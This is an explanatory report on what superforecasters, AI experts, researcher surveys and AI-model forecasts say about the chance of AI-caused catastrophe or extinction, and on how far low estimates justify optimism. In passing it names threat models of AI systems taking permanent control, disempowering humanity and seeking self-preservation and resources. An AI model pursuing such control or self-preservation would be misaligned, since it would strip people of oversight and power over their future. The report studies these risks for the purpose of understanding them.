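# Low forecasts of AI catastrophe by superforecasters and experts as evidence for optimism

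## What are the low estimates, and why are they cited as grounds for optimism?

One widely cited set of low estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and their median for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then was 2.13%. The AI experts who took part gave medians of 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe.

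The superforecasters, who had the best record of prediction, thought the danger was several times smaller than the subject experts did, and some readers find that reassuring. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on what kind of evidence a forecast is.

Before the tournament, anyone who wanted a number had to rely mostly on individual authors. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes how the project began. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI alone at one in ten. Many people repeated these personal estimates. After Covid-19 began, several commentators claimed to have predicted it. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock,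 a psychologist who had spent decades scoring predictions, looked for a systematic survey of what experts thought about such risks and found none. In the summer of 2021 they applied for a grant to run their own.

### Who the superforecasters are

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting the sort of events that intelligence analysts follow. The questions included the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). IARPA ranked the groups by Brier score, with the lowest score winning. The score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what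 happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then happened was off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the score. One who gave it 30% was off by 0.7, which adds 0.49.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which won every year. It took volunteers from around the world, tested and trained them, and had many of them work in teams. Each tournament year it moved the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to Mellers and colleagues, accurate forecasters tended to be good at inductive and numerical reasoning, to know more about politics, and to be more willing to look for reasons they might be wrong.

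Among enough volunteers, a few will top the table in a given year by luck, and they will usually fall back toward the average the next year, which is called regression toward the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not regress in this way for two years running, and stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. This is the best reason to think that they have real skill. Some of their accuracy may come from working in elite teams, because forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who worked together beat those who worked alone in all four years. But that hardly matters here, since the XPT also put its superforecasters in teams.

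The time scale matters more. Karger says superforecasters earned their name on questions about who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a country would see protests. The answers arrived within a year or two, so nobody earned the name by predicting the state of the world eighty years ahead.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Karger says the organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier authors had used "AI risk" for everything from public annoyance to human extinction. Participants received about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The tournament split the subject into two outcomes.

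A *catastrophe* is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. *Extinction* means that humanity dies out or falls below 5,000 people. If AI systems killed 99.9% of humanity, about eight million people would be left, so the event would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term than extinction, and writers define it differently. The narrower definition covers extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers. Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", also covers a future where people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, Ord would call that an existential catastrophe, but under the XPT's rules it would be neither extinction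 nor a catastrophe. A forecaster who thought this outcome quite likely could still have answered 0.38% without contradiction.

Figures from different studies are rarely directly comparable because the studies ask different questions. Ord's one in ten for AI is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is the chance of extinction by 2100. The gap between them partly reflects disagreement about the world and partly the difference in the question. In a later, smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI-caused existential catastrophe, and its sceptical group, made up mainly of superforecasters, answered 0.12%. This was lower than the 0.38% even though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but the group had been chosen for its scepticism.

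### How the tournament ran

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts worked at universities, companies and think tanks on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. A recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, along with a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial.

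There were 59 questions. Every participant had to forecast the main risks, including extinction caused by AI, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much a company would spend on the largest single AI training run by 2024, and could answer more if they wished.

The tournament had four stages. First, participants worked alone, giving a probability and their reasons before seeing anyone else's forecast. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss the questions online and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, which gave the tournament its name, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides tried to persuade each other. Finally, every team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and participants could change their answers again.

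At each stage the organisers asked forecasters for a *rationale*, the written reasons behind a forecast, and each team summarised the main arguments its members had made. The full record is more than five million words long. Surveys typically yield only numbers, but this record also lets readers look up the low forecasters' reasoning, which later sections draw on.

The organisers could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, because such a bonus works only if the answer is known while the forecaster still cares about the money. For questions that closed in 2024 or 2030, they set money aside and promised to pay by a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written at the planning stage, had suggested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say, and the XPT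 used a version of it for the long-run questions. The organisers also gave bonuses to people who combined accurate predictions of this kind with persuasive rationales.

People who cite the results often leave out how the long-run questions were rewarded. Each participant gave three numbers: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would answer, and a prediction of what the experts would answer. Only the two predictions could earn them money. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants' own beliefs were "unincentivised", and the published report relies mainly on those beliefs. The figure of 0.38% is therefore the sincere opinion of people who were earning money for accuracy on other questions in the same tournament, but not on this one.

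### The numbers

The table below gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in the rows for AI and nuclear war are specialists in that field, while those in the rows for any cause come from all the fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
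| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about the same | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |

The totals for all causes come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 summary of the working paper. The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI.

The experts and superforecasters gave practically the same tiny estimate of the risk from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, where the geological record supplies a base rate. This suggests that the experts' higher numbers on AI don't come from handling small probabilities badly, such as writing "3%" where a more practised forecaster would write "0.3%". Karger concludes that something other than a general habit of alarm must separate the groups on AI. The agreement also gives no sign that superforecasters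 push every risk toward zero. The groups agreed when they both had data, but they had little data on AI.

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought extinction was, given an AI catastrophe. It is rough because the person with the median answer on extinction need not be the person with the median answer on catastrophe. The result is about 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% divided by 2.13%) and 25% for the experts (3% divided by 12%). Since these are close, nearly all of the eightfold gap on extinction comes from disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place.

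The superforecasters also placed more than nine tenths of their 0.38% risk of extinction caused by AI in the second half of the century. Their median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. They gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%, though they considered AI five times as likely to cause extinction.

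These forecasts, including the 0.38% figure, were made before most people had used a chatbot. Participants could change them until 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. AI has since advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. They had given a probability of 2.3% to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

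### The argument for optimism

Others have used these figures in their own work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much risk of AI disaster a society should accept in return for faster growth, sets out several illustrative levels of risk. It lists "Superforecasters" as the view matching one of them, 0.38%, and calls that scenario "Nothing Ever Changes".

Clancy (2023) relies more heavily on the tournament. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, he asks whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also hastens the day when small groups can engineer a plague. In his preferred model, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the added risk of death stays below about 0.12% a year. The XPT forecasts, converted to yearly rates, imply a risk of between 0.002% and 0.04%, so the benefits are greater. If the true risk were three times the top of that range,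 the benefits and harm would be about equal. Clancy calls the forecasts the "gold standard" for this purpose and places the burden of proof on anyone who would start from different ones. He argues that no better estimates exist, since these came from many people with a record of accuracy who had access to experts and a reason to try hard. He does not claim that the forecasts are correct, and he points out that superforecasters and experts disagree about pandemics as well.

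The same thinking carries over to AI. Stated as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. Superforecasters give better probabilities for uncertain events than almost anyone else. They went on doing so after they had been singled out, so luck does not explain their record.
2. In the XPT, 89 of them had months to study the case for AI risk, with experts on their own teams to put it to them and answer objections.
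3. They had no stake in the answer. Their careers did not depend on AI being dangerous, or on its being safe, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for good explanations.
4. At the end of all this their median was still 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 and 2.13% for AI catastrophe.
5. When skilled judges without a stake in a question have studied it at length, an outsider who has done less work should move most of the way to their estimate.
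6. An outsider should therefore think an AI catastrophe this century unlikely, at a few percent, and AI extinction very unlikely, at well under 1%.

This is a respectable argument, and people reason the same way when they get a second opinion from a good doctor. Because superforecasters came to the subject from outside, it also answers an obvious complaint about the experts, that people who believe AI is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers.

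Some of the premises are better supported than others. Premise 4 is a matter of record, and the tournament's final rounds did little to change it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, that neither side materially changed the other's views. Premise 1 holds for questions that close within a year or two, but the same paper acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. Premise 2 is true but incomplete. By Clancy's account, the typical participant put in dozens of hours, but those hours had to cover nuclear war, pandemics and many other topics besides AI. Premise 3 needs the correction about payment, because the accuracy bonuses did not apply to the forecasts for 2100. The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least direct evidence. Anyone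 who accepts it has to believe that skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to some degree to predicting the year 2100, and that the forecasters' conclusions provide some evidence beyond the arguments that led to them.

The experts' median forecast implies an 88% chance that AI causes no catastrophe by 2100, so both groups think humanity will probably avoid one. The low figures bear on how much to worry and how much to spend, and the superforecasters were less relaxed about AI than people who cite them sometimes imply. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second only in the later survey, when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending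 nothing on any of these risks. A small probability of a very large loss can justify giving AI such high priority, since a 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

### Two ways to read a forecast

Suppose a mechanic tells a car owner that the car will fail its inspection because the brake pads are two millimetres thick and the law requires three. The owner can measure the pads and look up the law, and after that the mechanic's opinion adds almost nothing, because it only summarized those facts. But if the mechanic says that the engine sounds wrong, cannot explain further, and has been right about such engines for thirty years, the opinion itself is useful because it tells the owner something they have no other way to learn.

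A forecast of AI extinction can be read in two ways. As a *summary of reasons*, 0.38% is shorthand for arguments that the superforecasters wrote down, which a reader can judge directly. As *testimony*, the number is evidence because of who gave it, even for a reader who finds the written arguments weak. The case for optimism depends at least partly on the second reading. If the forecast is only a summary, premises 1 to 3 help a reader decide whether the rationales are worth reading, but once the reader has finished them, the forecasters' credentials add no further support.

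Karger says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain which mechanisms matter. He thinks this partly explains why US intelligence agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts whose accuracy was well established. That was arguably irrational, since those forecasts had a good record on questions of the same kind, and a number with such a record is useful even if nobody can explain it. This reasoning doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction, because none have been scored.

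The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a piece of testimony is as evidence for or against a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

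How far a low forecast from a panel of skilled forecasters should lower a reader's estimate of the risk depends on how likely the panel would be to give one if a catastrophe were coming, compared with if none were. In an example with invented numbers, a reader begins with a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the panel would give a low forecast 90% of the time if no catastrophe were coming. If one were coming, the warning signs might be plain enough for good forecasters to catch, and the panel would give a low forecast only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth, so the odds drop to 1 to 81 and the reader's 10% becomes about 1.2%. But the signs might be faint this far ahead, and the panel might still give a low forecast 60% of the time. The ratio is then two thirds, and 10% becomes about 7%. If the panel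 would give a low forecast 90% of the time in either case, perhaps because its members distrust any prediction of the end of the world, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%.

This calculation depends on whether the panel's members, in the summer of 2022, would have given a noticeably higher number if AI were in fact going to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't use the panel's actual figure, so a reader who has learned only that the panel "came out low" would get the same result whether the median was 0.38% or 0.5%.

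The same test applies to the experts' 12%. People who expected less trouble from AI may have gone into other work, so those who chose to study AI risk might be about as likely to report a figure near 12% in a safe world as in a dangerous one. If so, their figure should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk either.

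## What do expert surveys and later forecasts say?

The XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, so anyone citing a low estimate in late 2026 needs a newer one. The closest successor is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

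LEAP requires much less work from its members than the XPT did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three waves the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which covered several questions. They did not spend months debating people who disagreed with them, as XPT participants did. But they have seen how AI developed between 2022 and 2026.

### The estimates of 2026

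The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the XPT, the institute had recorded medians of 0.35%, 5% and 12% from AI experts for the same dates, and 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13% from superforecasters.

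For 2100, the LEAP experts' figure is about midway, in ratio terms, between those of the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 XPT. The LEAP experts are different people from the XPT experts, and the XPT had advertised for participants who had studied existential risk, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The LEAP experts' figure is a little over twice the 2022 superforecasters' for risk by 2100, but thirty times theirs for risk by 2030. Spread evenly over each period, the LEAP medians come to between 0.06% and 0.09% a year throughout the century, whereas the superforecasters put almost no risk before 2030.

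The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for the experts. It also reports how their answers changed when they had to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

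So the headline figure of 5% combines a judgement about how dangerous AI would be with a guess about how fast it will come. A single person who held all of these views, and thought only the slow and rapid futures were possible, would have to give rapid progress a three in eight chance to arrive at 5% overall, since 3/8 of 10% plus 5/8 of 2% is 5%. The figures for 2030 and 2050 imply a chance of about one in four. These estimates are rough, because a group's medians need not be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs would be, and there is also a scenario of moderate progress. But a reader who accepts the panel's views on danger and expects AI to advance faster than the panel does should end up above 5%.

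Faster progress also changes what the experts think the main threat is. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario.

### Rising expectations of AI

A month earlier, in the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute had repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. In nine months the experts'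 average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

On some questions, the superforecasters now expect AI to advance sooner than the experts do. They gave a median date of 2028, compared with the experts' 2030, for an AI system to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning affordable AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Any remaining disagreement between the two groups about catastrophe can therefore hardly come from superforecasters expecting much weaker AI.

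AI is progressing faster than both groups expected. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April, the best AI system could do software tasks of about an hour and a half at an 80% success rate. The experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. This is one benchmark, and it covers only software, but it is a reason to give the rapid-progress figures more weight than they have in the 5% figure.

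About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Small disasters and very large ones

The same people who think a catastrophe unlikely expect AI to do serious harm. In the ninth wave, the Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

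The superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups here, so the low extinction forecasts they made in 2022 were not the result of a habit of dismissing anything that sounds like an AI disaster.

Few forecasts cover the middle of the range between 50 deaths and 800 million. One is from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study that surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if language models reach several new capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Held constant for 25 years, those rates amount to total risks of about 7% and 31%.

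The probability falls from 62% for the small event to 2% for the catastrophe partly because very large disasters are rarer than small ones. Some forecasters also wrote in their ninth-wave rationales that they expected smaller disasters to act as warnings, after which governments would impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

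These forecasters give low numbers partly because they expect people to be alarmed enough to take political action. Their forecasts would be too low if too many people took them as a reason to relax.

The threshold also excludes some grave outcomes that need not kill anyone. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

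### What AI researchers said in 2023

Outside the Institute's work, the most quoted figure is 5%, from surveys of researchers who publish on AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the fullest account in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which first circulated in 2024 and came out in a journal in October 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part.

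Nearly all of them answered a question about the long run. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

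Respondents then got one of three questions that dealt with extinction directly:

- Of the 1,321 who gave a probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 47% answered 10% or more. The median was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which reuses the data.
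- Another 661 gave a probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI leads to the same result. Here 51% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%.
- The remaining 655 got the general question with a limit of 100 years, and 41% answered 10% or more.

The question about losing control of AI drew higher answers than the general question about AI causing extinction. It should have drawn lower ones, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but with samples this large it is hard to attribute the whole difference to chance. The next section returns to how wording can affect answers.

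Researchers' median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It stayed there between the 2022 and 2023 surveys even though researchers brought forward their expected date for machines that beat humans at every task by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047. The mean fell from 14% to 9% over the same period. Many respondents may have written "5%" more as shorthand for "unlikely, but I would not rule it out" than as a calculated estimate. If so, the stability of the median over seven years is very weak evidence about the risk.

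These answers are three years old. Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described that round's results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human side of a comparison.

### Surveys that asked something else

Several newer surveys appear in the same debates, and some seem to contradict the 5%. Most of them measured something different.

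In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team published its analysis in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In a summary for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team members answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". About 3% of respondents named an existential threat, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the same respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks.

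The open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents, which critics say the survey of AI authors did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from one of that survey's participants, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, that it invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take the possibility seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. But people's greatest worry doesn't show how probable they think extinction is. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and expects widespread disinformation next year may well write down disinformation. In Grace's own survey, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of the same people gave extinction a worryingly high probability.

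Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 to find out why they disagree. According to Intelligibberish, their views fell into two clusters, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an advanced system would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal. Those who knew the safety literature best worried most. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may choose to study them, and a single survey is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

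*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports much higher estimates than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The two panels may not disagree much, because they used different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial condition is close to LEAP's threshold for a smaller harm, to which LEAP's experts gave 62% by 2050.

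*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy, and someone could hold it whether they put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% or 2%.

### Is 5% a low figure?

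LEAP's 5% forecast is low as a prediction, but it is harder to call low as a level of risk to live with. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks. Spread evenly over the century, LEAP's 5% comes to about 0.35% in any five years, roughly a thirtieth of that limit. However, the catastrophe LEAP forecasts may be much larger. If the catastrophe in those frameworks kills a million people, a 10% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths. A 0.35% chance of an event that kills at least 800 million means at least 2.8 million expected deaths, or 28 times as many.

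The AI authors also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The middle 90% of their answers to the general extinction question ran from 0% to 70%. A reader who can't tell which of them is right might pick one at random and adopt that person's estimate, and would on average get the mean, 16.2%, rather than the median, 5%. The main argument for the median is that a few careless answers of 90% cannot drag it upward. Still, it would be wrong to describe 5% as what AI researchers believe, because it is only the point that divides their answers into equal halves.

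### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a weekly set of forecasts made by AI models. AIRO uses the median answer from four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

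On 10 September the models' forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, or about 1.6, 3 and 2.5 times the LEAP experts' medians. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models' forecast was 19% and the LEAP experts' was 10%. AI accounts for most of that nine-point difference.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median implies that the other three all gave at least 4.5%, so only Opus 5 gave a figure near that of the human experts.

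AIRO challenges the argument that skilled forecasters give low numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. If accuracy on short-run questions is a reason to trust a forecaster about the year 2100, the best models now deserve about as much trust as the superforecasters, and the models' figure is nearly six times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. The objection that nobody has tested the models on distant, unprecedented events applies equally to the superforecasters.

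A better reason for caution is that the models may be repeating what people have published. Kauk asked 241 language models, without web access, the general extinction question from the AI-author survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. AIRO's models can look up the LEAP and XPT results directly, but they evidently do not just copy them, because their forecasts are higher.

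### The figures side by side

Rows with the same letter in the last column cover the same outcome, so readers can compare their medians for the same date, allowing for differences in who answered and when. Comparing rows with different letters is misleading. The two LEAP rows for slow and rapid progress are conditional forecasts, so each applies only if AI develops at that speed.

| Source | Date | Group | Outcome | Horizon | Median | Comparable |
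|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% | A |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 | AI experts | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% | A |
| LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | A |
| LEAP Wave 9, slow progress | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | A, conditional |
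| LEAP Wave 9, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% | A, conditional |
| AIRO | Sept 2026 | Four AI models | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | A |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | B |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | B |
| Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | AI authors | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | No limit | 5% | C |
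| Kauk | Nov 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | No limit | 10% | C |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016, 2022 and 2023 | AI authors | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines outdo humans at every task | Long run | 5% each time | D |
| LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | E |
| LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Superforecasters | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% | E |
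| LEAP Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Public | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 35% | E |

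## Who was asked, and how reliable are the numbers?

In 2022 the AI experts in the XPT put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and in 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel put it at 5%. People quote both figures as the view of AI experts. Part of the difference probably comes from whom the organisers invited, but the format of a question can change the answers far more.

### Who took part in the XPT

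The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts by writing to existential-risk organisations, university departments and company research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest, and the Institute chose 80 based on their publications and work history. Only 32 of the 80 were AI specialists. Another 15 were generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, and the rest specialised in other threats.

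According to the XPT working paper, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. The paper also reports that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

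If the experts who went to meetups were more worried than the others, they raised the experts' median, but by a limited amount. In the extreme case, the 42 meetup-goers in a group of 100 experts would have given the 42 highest answers. Without them, the median would fall from about the 50th-lowest answer to about the 29th. If the nine meetup-goers in a group of 100 superforecasters had given the nine highest answers, leaving them out would lower the median only to the 46th. This community could therefore have had a large effect on the experts' median but only a small one on the superforecasters'. The 42% covers experts in every field, and the share among the 32 AI specialists may have been higher or lower.

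The generalists' answers fit this explanation. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the generalists, who study existential risk for a living, gave the highest median of any group for extinction caused by AI, 4.75%. The AI specialists gave 3%. The generalists may know the arguments better, and 15 people is a small sample. But many of the experts probably joined the tournament because they already took the danger seriously, which would make their median a poor measure of what the AI field thinks.

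Self-selection also affected which superforecasters took part. Those who thought human extinction was a silly subject were unlikely to sign up for months of debate about it, so the group's 0.38% forecast may be higher than what superforecasters in general would have given.

Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% versus 19%), leaving 111 people who completed all four stages, of whom 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts. The organisers kept data from people who left in some of their analyses, but only about half the experts remained by the later stages of debate. Nobody knows whether the experts who stayed were more worried than those who quit.

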